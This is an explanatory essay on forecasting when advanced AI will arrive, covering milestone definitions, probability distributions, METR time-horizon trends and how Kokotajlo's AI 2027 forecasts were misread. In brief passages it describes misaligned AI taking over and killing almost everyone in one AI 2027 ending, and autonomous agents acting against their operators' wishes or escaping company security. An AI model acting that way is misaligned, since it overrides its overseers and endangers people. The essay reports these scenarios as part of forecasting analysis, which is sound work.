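# Will AI make the world very unusual by 2030? The evidence, and how firmly to hold a view

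## What is being forecast and how a forecast is written

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability or have a specified effect on the world. Forecasters usually give a timeline, which is a set of probabilities for when the milestone might arrive. AI researchers, economists, company executives, non-profit groups and users of public prediction platforms all make such forecasts, and their central dates range from the next year or two into the next century.

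Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive moved much earlier between 2020 and 2026. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something comparable to a human brain, and her model gave a median date of 2050. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were then at about 2070. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that they had fallen to about 2033 by early 2026. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's remark that "short" timelines used to mean ten to twenty years, which is roughly what many people now call long. But in December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, delayed its median date for the full automation of coding by three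 to five years. In November 2026 the group published an update entitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research.

Those dates are for several different events, so readers need to know which event each forecast describes before comparing them. Cotra was forecasting AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, while Metaculus uses its own criteria, which are easier to meet than many definitions of general intelligence.

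### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most familiar of the terms. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, quotes a 1997 definition under which an AGI would be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plainest current definition, and the one to assume unless a forecaster gives another, is AI that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, uses a slightly stricter definition, under which AI must do almost all such tasks better than people.

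Academic surveys have tended to use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but they have defined it in two quite different ways. In a survey published in 2016, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical human. In surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked about unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues use both definitions in the same review.

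The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly drops the term AGI and defines narrower milestones. An automated coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Under the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), this milestone is met if the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

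| Milestone, lowest bar first | What the AI can do | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the coding work of a leading AI company | AI Futures Project |
| HLMI, older wording | Most human professions, as well as a typical human | Müller and Bostrom |
| AGI | Almost all cognitive tasks, at least as well as people | 80,000 Hours, with "better than" |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, as well as the top experts | AI Futures Project |
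| HLMI, newer wording | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |

The order is approximate. "Most human professions" includes a good deal of manual work, so an AI without a capable robot body could qualify as AGI and still fail to meet the older HLMI standard. The AI Futures Project also tracks a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of AI research, not only the coding. It places superintelligence above TED-AI and defines it as an AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional.

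Transformative AI has no fixed place in the table because it is defined by its effects rather than its skills. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2016, meant a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and forecasters have often taken this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord's threshold is a doubling of the rate of technological progress, or something of similar weight, such as half of all people becoming permanently unemployable. Roughly, Ord's threshold belongs near TED-AI and Karnofsky's above it. But drastic effects could follow soon after the automated coder if automated research quickly delivers everything else, or come decades after AGI if firms and regulators absorb the technology slowly.

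### One year, several events

Three people who all say "2030" may be forecasting different things. One follows 80,000 Hours and means "a system capable of doing almost all cognitive tasks better than humans". Another follows Ord and means AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and is "powerful enough to take over the world were it misaligned" (if its aims differed from those its makers intended). The third has answered the question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and means a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more to run than five times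 the equivalent human labour.

Suppose that in 2030 a company has a system in its own data centre that beats ordinary people at almost all cognitive tasks, but it costs ten times as much as a human worker and is not for sale. Someone who followed 80,000 Hours would be right. The Institute's panel would have to answer no, however skilled the system was, because of its cost and because nobody else could buy it. Someone who followed Ord would want to know what the system could do if it turned against its owners, and whether research had sped up.

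Sarma and colleagues sort such cases into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people use it in ordinary products and workflows. Finally, productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states begin to shift measurably. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Wording alone can also change answers by decades. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

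Better definitions would not end the argument, though. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that careful forecasters say which milestone they mean.

### Forecasting a vague threshold

Some critics go further and call terms such as AGI useless, because people might not agree on the year it arrived even after the event. Ord responds by comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers setting out from the valley bring ropes, because visibility inside the cloud will be poor, and cameras for the view from above. The haze thickens and later thins so gradually that no one can say exactly when they entered the cloud or left it. They still passed through it,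 and it was sensible to pack the ropes and cameras.

Ord accepts that, as the comparison with a cloud implies, the concept of AGI is most useful from a distance and least useful when systems are near its boundary. In February 2026 *Nature* published an article arguing that existing systems already amount to AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but thinks the matter is debatable. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French non-profit SaferAI, says the term made sense when AI systems only played chess or Go but means less now that they are fairly general. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) relays his remarks from The Guardian.

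If the definition of AGI is vague, reasonable people could differ by two or three years over when AI met it. That hardly affects a forecast whose plausible dates span half a century, but it matters a great deal for a bet on whether AGI will exist by the end of 2029.

One remedy is to define the threshold more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute did so with its percentiles and cost ceiling, and it lets a majority of its own panel decide whether AGI has arrived. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard, divides general intelligence into ten domains borrowed from human psychometrics, and scores AI systems on them. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. However, Sarma and colleagues point out that prediction platforms need criteria that someone can check, and that such criteria describe a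 narrower achievement, which is easier to reach. This probably makes the platforms' dates earlier, and a forecaster can be right about an event that few people cared about. Ord prefers to leave the threshold imprecise and choose it for its use in planning, as the point after which plans still under way are likely to be seriously disrupted.

### Probabilities over dates

A timeline is a probability distribution over T, the date the milestone arrives. The cumulative curve, F(t), gives the probability that T falls on or before date t. It starts near zero and climbs but need not reach 100%, since the milestone might never arrive. The steeper the curve is in a given year, the more likely the milestone is to arrive that year.

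- The mode is the single most likely date, where the curve is steepest.
- The median is the date at which F(t) = 50%.
- The 80% interval runs from the date at which F(t) = 10% to the date at which F(t) = 90%, which leaves a one-in-five chance that T falls outside it.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The forecast has what statisticians call a long right tail, with the 10% date five years before the median and the 90% date more than fifty years after it. The group has since revised its forecasts, but this shape is typical.

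The mode, the median and the end of the interval can lie far apart even when nothing about the situation changes, partly because a milestone that has not yet arrived cannot arrive earlier than today, while nothing sets a latest date. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it has not arrived already. The most likely single year is then the first, at 10%, against 9% for the second and 8.1% for the third. Yet the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until the seventh year, or 90% until the twenty-second.

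The yearly chance may well fall over time, which would stretch the tail further. 80,000 Hours argues that computing power and the research workforce cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030, so if AI that contributes to AI research has not arrived by about 2028–2032, the yearly chance of getting it should then fall substantially. If the yearly chance in the example drops from 10% to 3% after the fifth year, the mode stays the same, but the median moves to the eleventh year and the 90% date to the sixty-fourth.

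Uncertainty about speed also stretches a forecast further toward late dates than early ones. If the remaining distance takes six years at the expected pace, doubling the pace brings the date forward by three years, while halving it pushes the date back by six. Forecasters also allow for their own mistakes. Lifland's model gave a 90% date of 2062, and he moved it to 2085 after weighing what the model left out.

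Anyone given a single year needs to know which of these points it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives an example. The scenario it introduces follows AI progress to an intelligence explosion. By the time it launched, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median to 2028, but the team kept the story centred on 2027, partly because that was still his mode.

### Conditional forecasts

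A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true, and people often drop the condition when they repeat the number. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median answers were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives unconditional chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, though medians from two separate questions need not multiply exactly. On these figures, AGI by 2050 is somewhat less likely than not, and the chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

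Other conditions concern what people decide to do. The AI Futures Project describes its August 2026 forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AI with transformative effects within the next few years at roughly 40%, "absent a major pause". *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, not a prediction, shows how much such a condition can matter. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have come in 2030, until 2040.

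To get from a forecast of this kind to an unconditional one, a reader has to supply the chance of a slowdown:

P(by 2030) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2030 if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2030 if slowdown)

A hypothetical forecaster who gives the milestone a 40% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and who thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, should give it 32.5% overall. The AI Futures Project's dates are hard to compare with the Institute's 2050, even apart from their definitions, because the two treat slowdowns differently. The AI Futures Project leaves out worlds in which people choose to slow down, while the Institute's figure includes them only if AGI still arrives before 2100.

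### The kinds of evidence

Forecasters estimate these probabilities from several kinds of evidence. Measured trends in capability and revenue indicate where AI would be in a given year if recent growth continued. Figures on chips, electricity, money and researchers help them judge whether that growth can continue. Models of AI doing AI research help them estimate whether progress might speed itself up, and by how much. Economic data and the history of technologies such as electricity are evidence of how quickly a capability changes the way people work and produce. Surveys, forecasting panels, company leaders' statements and market prices show what informed people believe, or at least what they are willing to say or pay for. The record of earlier forecasts is the only direct check on how far to trust any of these methods.

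## A specific date and a broad expectation

"AGI will arrive in 2028" is a date estimate, which is true only if one event, under one definition, happens in that year. "The world will be very unusual by 2030" is a broad expectation, which is true if any one of several drastic changes has happened by then. The two claims rest on different evidence and can be wrong in different ways, so the second is not just a vaguer version of the first.

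A forecaster who names 2028 has to estimate how fast AI is improving and how much more improvement AGI requires, and modest changes in either estimate move the date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because he now thought AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete, measured in the time a skilled person needs) was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as the group had previously assumed. He had also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. Such revisions matter less to a broad expectation for 2030, because both medians fall before then and because AI could disrupt the world without fully automating coding.

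If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2029, the forecast of 2028 is wrong, though for most purposes a one-year error matters little. The broad expectation holds in either case. It fails only if nothing on the list has happened by the end of 2030, and that failure would be much harder to explain away.

Many forecasts fall between the two. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He names a single event but allows for it to happen at any time up to the deadline.

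### Kokotajlo's distribution

In his essay for Forethought, Ord examines Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI, the point at which AI matches the top human experts. The mode was 2028 and the median was 2030, as in the forecast Kokotajlo gave in January 2026. The 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo is one of the best-known forecasters of early dates, yet he gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by 2028, the year he considered most likely.

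Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term:

| Presidential term | Chance that TED-AI arrives during it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| All later terms | 24% | 100% |

Kokotajlo's 10% date fell in 2027, so at least 10 of the 28 percentage points belong to the time before 2028. That leaves at most about 18% for TED-AI arriving in 2028, his most likely year. By his own numbers, a forecast naming that year had a more than 80% chance of being wrong, while a forecast of "by January 2033" had a 63% chance of being right.

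Suppose that January 2029 comes and TED-AI does not exist. Someone who had held this distribution and learned nothing else would divide the remaining probabilities by 72%. The next presidential term would get 49%, the one after it 18%, and all later terms 33%. The forecaster would still see an almost even chance of TED-AI within four years, though anyone who had heard only "2028" would think the forecast had been refuted.

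Ord thinks much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of a curve like this one. People who worry about AI, and people who are excited by it, point out that it could transform the world within a few years. More conservative people reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both claims are true on Ord's own distribution.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at around 20%, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. Patel had expected a debate, but both men thought either probability was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

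### What breadth adds

Suppose a forecaster lists five drastic changes and gives each a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2030. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). If either all five happen or none do, the chance is only 25%, the same as for any single change.

Reality is probably somewhere in between, because some of the changes have causes in common. Say there is a 25% chance that AI takes over most AI research by 2030. If it does, each of the five changes has an 80% chance; if it does not, each has a chance of 6.7%. Each change still has a 25% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now

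0.25 × (1 − 0.2⁵) + 0.75 × (1 − 0.933⁵) ≈ 47%

Someone who treated the changes as independent would overstate the case by nearly thirty percentage points.

Adding a condition to the list therefore helps most when it could be met without the others. Very fast economic growth, very fast research and mass unemployment would probably all follow from AI that does most cognitive work cheaply, so listing all three makes a forecast only slightly more likely to come true than listing the likeliest one. Harm caused by autonomous agents adds more, because it could come from much less capable AI. So does emergency politics, which might begin because people fear a system that nobody has built yet, and might then prevent the other changes. For example, a government that halted AI development in 2028 would make the world very unusual in one respect while keeping it more normal in the rest.

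Even if the changes share causes, the chance of at least one happening is at least the chance of the most likely one and at most the sum of all their chances. The lower limit is useful when someone already has a strong view about one change. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows AI down, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). A person who accepts that figure and thinks a slowdown is unlikely should put the chance of a "very unusual" world by 2030 at not much less than a third before considering anything else.

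### Detail and likelihood in AI 2027

Adding alternatives to a forecast with "or" makes it more likely to come true, while adding details with "and" makes it less likely. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A, so it can't exceed the chance of A alone. People often judge the combination to be more likely, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one of their experiments, professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group, asked for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations, gave higher estimates, even though every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter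 one. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

Detailed scenarios about AI invite the same mistake. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI agents improve through 2026. In early 2027 the Chinese government steals the leading American company's model, and by the end of that year AI has automated its own development and become superintelligent. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on and misaligned AI has killed almost everyone by 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps control of its AI. The authors wanted to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" and accepted that this meant depicting one future among many.

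If such a story makes twenty claims, each 90% likely given that all the earlier ones came true, the whole story has a 12% chance of coming true. Some of the claims in AI 2027 were much less likely than 90%. Lifland, a co-author, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP) that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals they assigned to the misaligned AI. They had to choose some goals, and any specific choice would have been improbable.

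In the same interview, Lifland says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives readers specific hypotheses to dispute and forces the writers to find out whether their ideas fit together. On the largest questions, such as timing, whether the AI would be misaligned and how far governments would step in, the authors tried to choose what they thought most likely. For smaller details, they aimed only for plausibility. In the hopeful ending, they tried to give humanity a comfortable margin of safety but could not make the international politics believable.

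Lifland also points out an error in the other direction. Suppose some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will leave it out every time. But the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67%, so the story will be too normal. He suspects that AI 2027 contained too few strange events for this reason, though including more would have given critics more to mock. A forecaster can have good reason to expect some large surprise by 2030 without being able to write a believable scene in which any particular one occurs.

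So AI 2027 should be judged on its claims about the order and speed of events, not on whether every event in it occurs. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group's own first check, estimated that real progress had run at 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, the group's estimate was roughly 70–90%.

### A checklist for 2030

A broad expectation, by contrast, can be too vague to test. A forecaster who expects "a very unusual world" by 2030 could claim success almost whatever happens, since someone from 2019 might already find 2026 very unusual. If no outcome would count against the forecast, it contains no information. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down in advance which conditions would count as "very unusual", with a threshold for each.

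The most extreme scenarios are too demanding to serve as thresholds for 2030. Even in AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's later proposal for slowing AI down, economic growth roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). A world could fall far short of that and still be very unusual. The thresholds below are illustrative, and are meant to be well outside ordinary experience and possible to check.

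| Condition | Possible threshold, by the end of 2030 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | World output grows by at least 10% in one year | Not met |
| Pace of research | A panel of scientists chosen in advance judges that at least three fields outside computing are advancing at twice their 2025 rate | Not met, though AI research itself had sped up |
| Employment | The share of American adults in paid work stays ten percentage points below its 2025 level for a full year | Not met |
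| Harm by autonomous agents | An AI acting against its operators' wishes causes 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage | Not met, though smaller incidents had occurred |
| Emergency politics | The United States, China or the European Union orders a halt to frontier AI development | Not met, though legislators had proposed a ban on superintelligence |

World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, so growth of 10% would be hard to mistake for an ordinary boom. Growth had not reached that rate by late 2026. AI companies' revenue is a poor substitute for this measure because it can multiply several times before it makes much difference to the world economy.

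AI had made the clearest start on the condition about the pace of research. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* cites METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI research had accelerated at Anthropic. In his interview with Christiano, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, as METR found. That finding covers only progress in AI, whereas Ord's threshold for transformative AI is a doubling of technological progress across the world. Mathematics might be the next field to double its pace. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A paper on one problem does not show that a whole field has doubled its pace, which is why the threshold relies on a panel's judgement.

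A threshold for employment has to include how long the fall lasts. The pandemic cut the share of American adults in work by nearly ten points in two months in the spring of 2020, and the share regained most of that loss within a year or so. By late 2026, AI had caused no fall on that scale.

Agents had caused security incidents by then, but none came close to the threshold. The AI Futures Project judged in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents. That makes a serious incident easier to imagine, but it is weak evidence about how much damage one would do.

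Politicians were busy with AI but not yet treating it as an emergency. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reported that the senator had arranged for three prominent AI researchers and campaigners to address colleagues from both parties on 16 September. A week later he and Representative Greg Casar put forward a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and on 30 September Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Legislatures usually deal with a worrying technology through letters, briefings and bills like these, not by ordering people to stop building it.

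A forecaster who uses such a list should assign a probability to each condition as well as to the list as a whole. If emergency politics were the only condition met in 2030, the broad expectation would have come true, but people who expected AI to transform the economy would have been wrong. The forecaster should also require that AI be the main cause, since a war or a pandemic could change employment or politics enough to meet a condition without AI.

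### How readers take a published year

Ord writes that most people read a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that the event has not happened, though academics may hope they will read it as a median. He expects people to complain about AI 2027 in this way when that year arrives, because so many people heard of the scenario and so many media outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

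The authors had tried to prevent the misunderstanding. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, announced it on Astral Codex Ten with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He told readers to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning a future faster than most of those the team considered likely. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely and that their medians were later. Even so, Lifland told AXRP that the title led more people to focus on timing than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 before publication would have required a lot of rewriting.

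In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his date back. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened by saying he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of the same story, shows that the Guardian mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" date. Readers were still likely to compare 2027 in the old forecast with 2034 for superintelligence in the new one, as that account also shows. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called the original prediction "too optimistic".

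The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which lists Kokotajlo's medians for AGI, here meaning TED-AI. Lifland inferred the first two medians from Kokotajlo's answers to related questions, and the last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April.

| When Kokotajlo gave the forecast | Median date for AGI |
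|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 |
| February to April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 |

The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later. His median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and he wrote in public that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. But his new median was 2030, and his most likely year had hardly changed. According to the AI Futures Project, the reports compared his old most likely year with dates from the new model, and they mistook the dates on the model's website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's. The website had labelled the dates as Lifland's, but the group still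 changed the default settings to Kokotajlo's.

Lifland's own forecasts were later than the model's. Two versions of the group's 2025 model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly higher bar than the automated coder. Lifland's median was 2030, because he did not fully trust the model. By January 2026, his median for the automated coder was around 2032, about a year and a half later than the new model's. The model's date had moved back by roughly three years and his by about two.

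The delay was already shrinking by April, as the last row of the table shows, and the group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo had given a median of 2028 when the scenario came out, and his record contains no median of 2034.

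Friendlier summaries can distort a forecast too. Introducing his conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil in November, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". But at the start of the conversation, Kokotajlo called the full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and allowed that it might come in 2028 or 2029. He said progress would then probably accelerate a lot, but he was uncertain about that as well. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline instead of one possibility. He still thought other forecasters were right to move toward earlier dates and should have done so months before.

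Companies also publish years without probabilities. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this to have proved clearly wrong by the middle of that year. How large a mistake that would be depends on the probability Anthropic had in mind, which is unclear. Some of its statements use phrases such as "we expect", which suggest a probability above 50%, while others are harder to interpret. A miss would be a modest mark against Anthropic's judgement if it meant 60%, but a serious one if it meant 95%.

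A forecaster can avoid these problems by publishing a few probabilities instead of a year, such as the chances of arrival by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Ord similarly divides the distribution by presidential term, a unit politicians already use. He imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to a policymaker, who concludes that TED-AI could arrive anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord thinks this is a much better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

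## Extrapolating measured capabilities and revenue

Many forecasters start from a measured trend. They choose a measure, such as the length of task AI can complete or the revenue of AI companies, and estimate how fast it is growing. Then they decide what level would count as transformative and work out when the trend will reach it. If the measure keeps doubling at a steady rate, the calculation is

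date = today + doubling time × log₂(level needed ÷ level now)

The forecast date depends less on the level needed than on the growth rate, because the number of doublings required rises only with the logarithm of that level. If the measure doubles every four months, setting the level ten times too low makes the forecast 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, too early. But if the measure actually doubles every eight months, the whole wait is twice as long. Most disputes about the method concern whether the measure tracks anything important and whether its growth will last.

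### How METR builds its time horizon

Forecasters rely on METR's time horizon more than any other measure. METR introduced it in March 2025 to get around a problem with ordinary benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems reach full marks on a new test too quickly for its scores to show a long trend, and that those scores can't be compared with scores on the harder test that replaces it. Measuring tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them puts very easy and very hard tests on a single scale.

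METR first collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest in the original suite were single steps that take a developer a few seconds, and the longest were research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. One task, according to emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. A longer one is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without duplicating any. According to *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus's critique of the method, the task's specification is 3,000 words long and people spent an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes on the task.

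METR then times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates the time where it has no measurement. It runs each AI on the same tasks, scores the results automatically and fits a logistic curve to them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI has a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out.

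| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Most of these figures appear in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Forecasters get different growth rates from the series depending on which start date they use. METR's original study found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 onwards, or grew 3.3-fold a year. On the larger task suite that METR (2026) released in January, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year. 80,000 Hours uses a doubling time of four months for the same period, or eightfold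 growth a year.

The faster rates are based on only about two years of models, and there is reason to expect some slowing. In 2024 AI companies began training models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. 80,000 Hours notes that reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training computation in 2024 and uses most of it now. Companies could therefore increase reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power, which they can't do again.

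### The measurement ceiling

By early 2026 the best models were succeeding at nearly everything METR could test them on. Most tasks in the original suite had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The enlarged suite had 31 long tasks, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. To estimate a model's time horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few that its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month doubling rate. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

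METR then added no new measurements to its page between May and early October. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement.

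### From three hours to a month of work

In May 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% success was about 3.1 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or 5.8 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 9.3 doublings away.

| Doubling time | A month of work | A year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | late 2027 | summer 2028 |
| Four months | spring 2028 | mid-2029 |
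| Seven months | autumn 2029 | autumn 2031 |

The choice of doubling time moves the first date by two years and the second by three. The starting value matters less. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives four hours for the best model on METR's chart in early 2026. Starting from that figure would bring each date forward by about a third of a doubling time.

These dates are for software, machine learning and security tasks, which are among the things AI does best. They are not dates for AGI, and they don't directly show when AI could do other work, such as management or law. 80,000 Hours still considers month-long tasks an important milestone, because an AI that could do them might be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, and a company could run millions of copies. If that sped up AI research, the trend would change.

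### Higher success rates

Forecasters who use the 50% time horizon get earlier dates. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 hours to a month of work, or 3.4 doublings, by the middle of 2027. METR reports the 50% figure because its measurements are most precise there, but few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time.

The failures aren't spread evenly, either. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% time horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A company can let the AI retry the tasks it sometimes completes, provided someone can tell which attempt worked. It still needs people for the tasks the AI never completes.

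Even an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs. If Mythos Preview's time horizons are 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, the curve through both points gives 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes. Raising the success rate from 80% to 99% at a given task length would take another 5.5 doublings of the time horizon, which is nearly two years if each takes four months and more than three years if each takes seven. METR's data provide little information about such high success rates, so these figures are only a rough guide.

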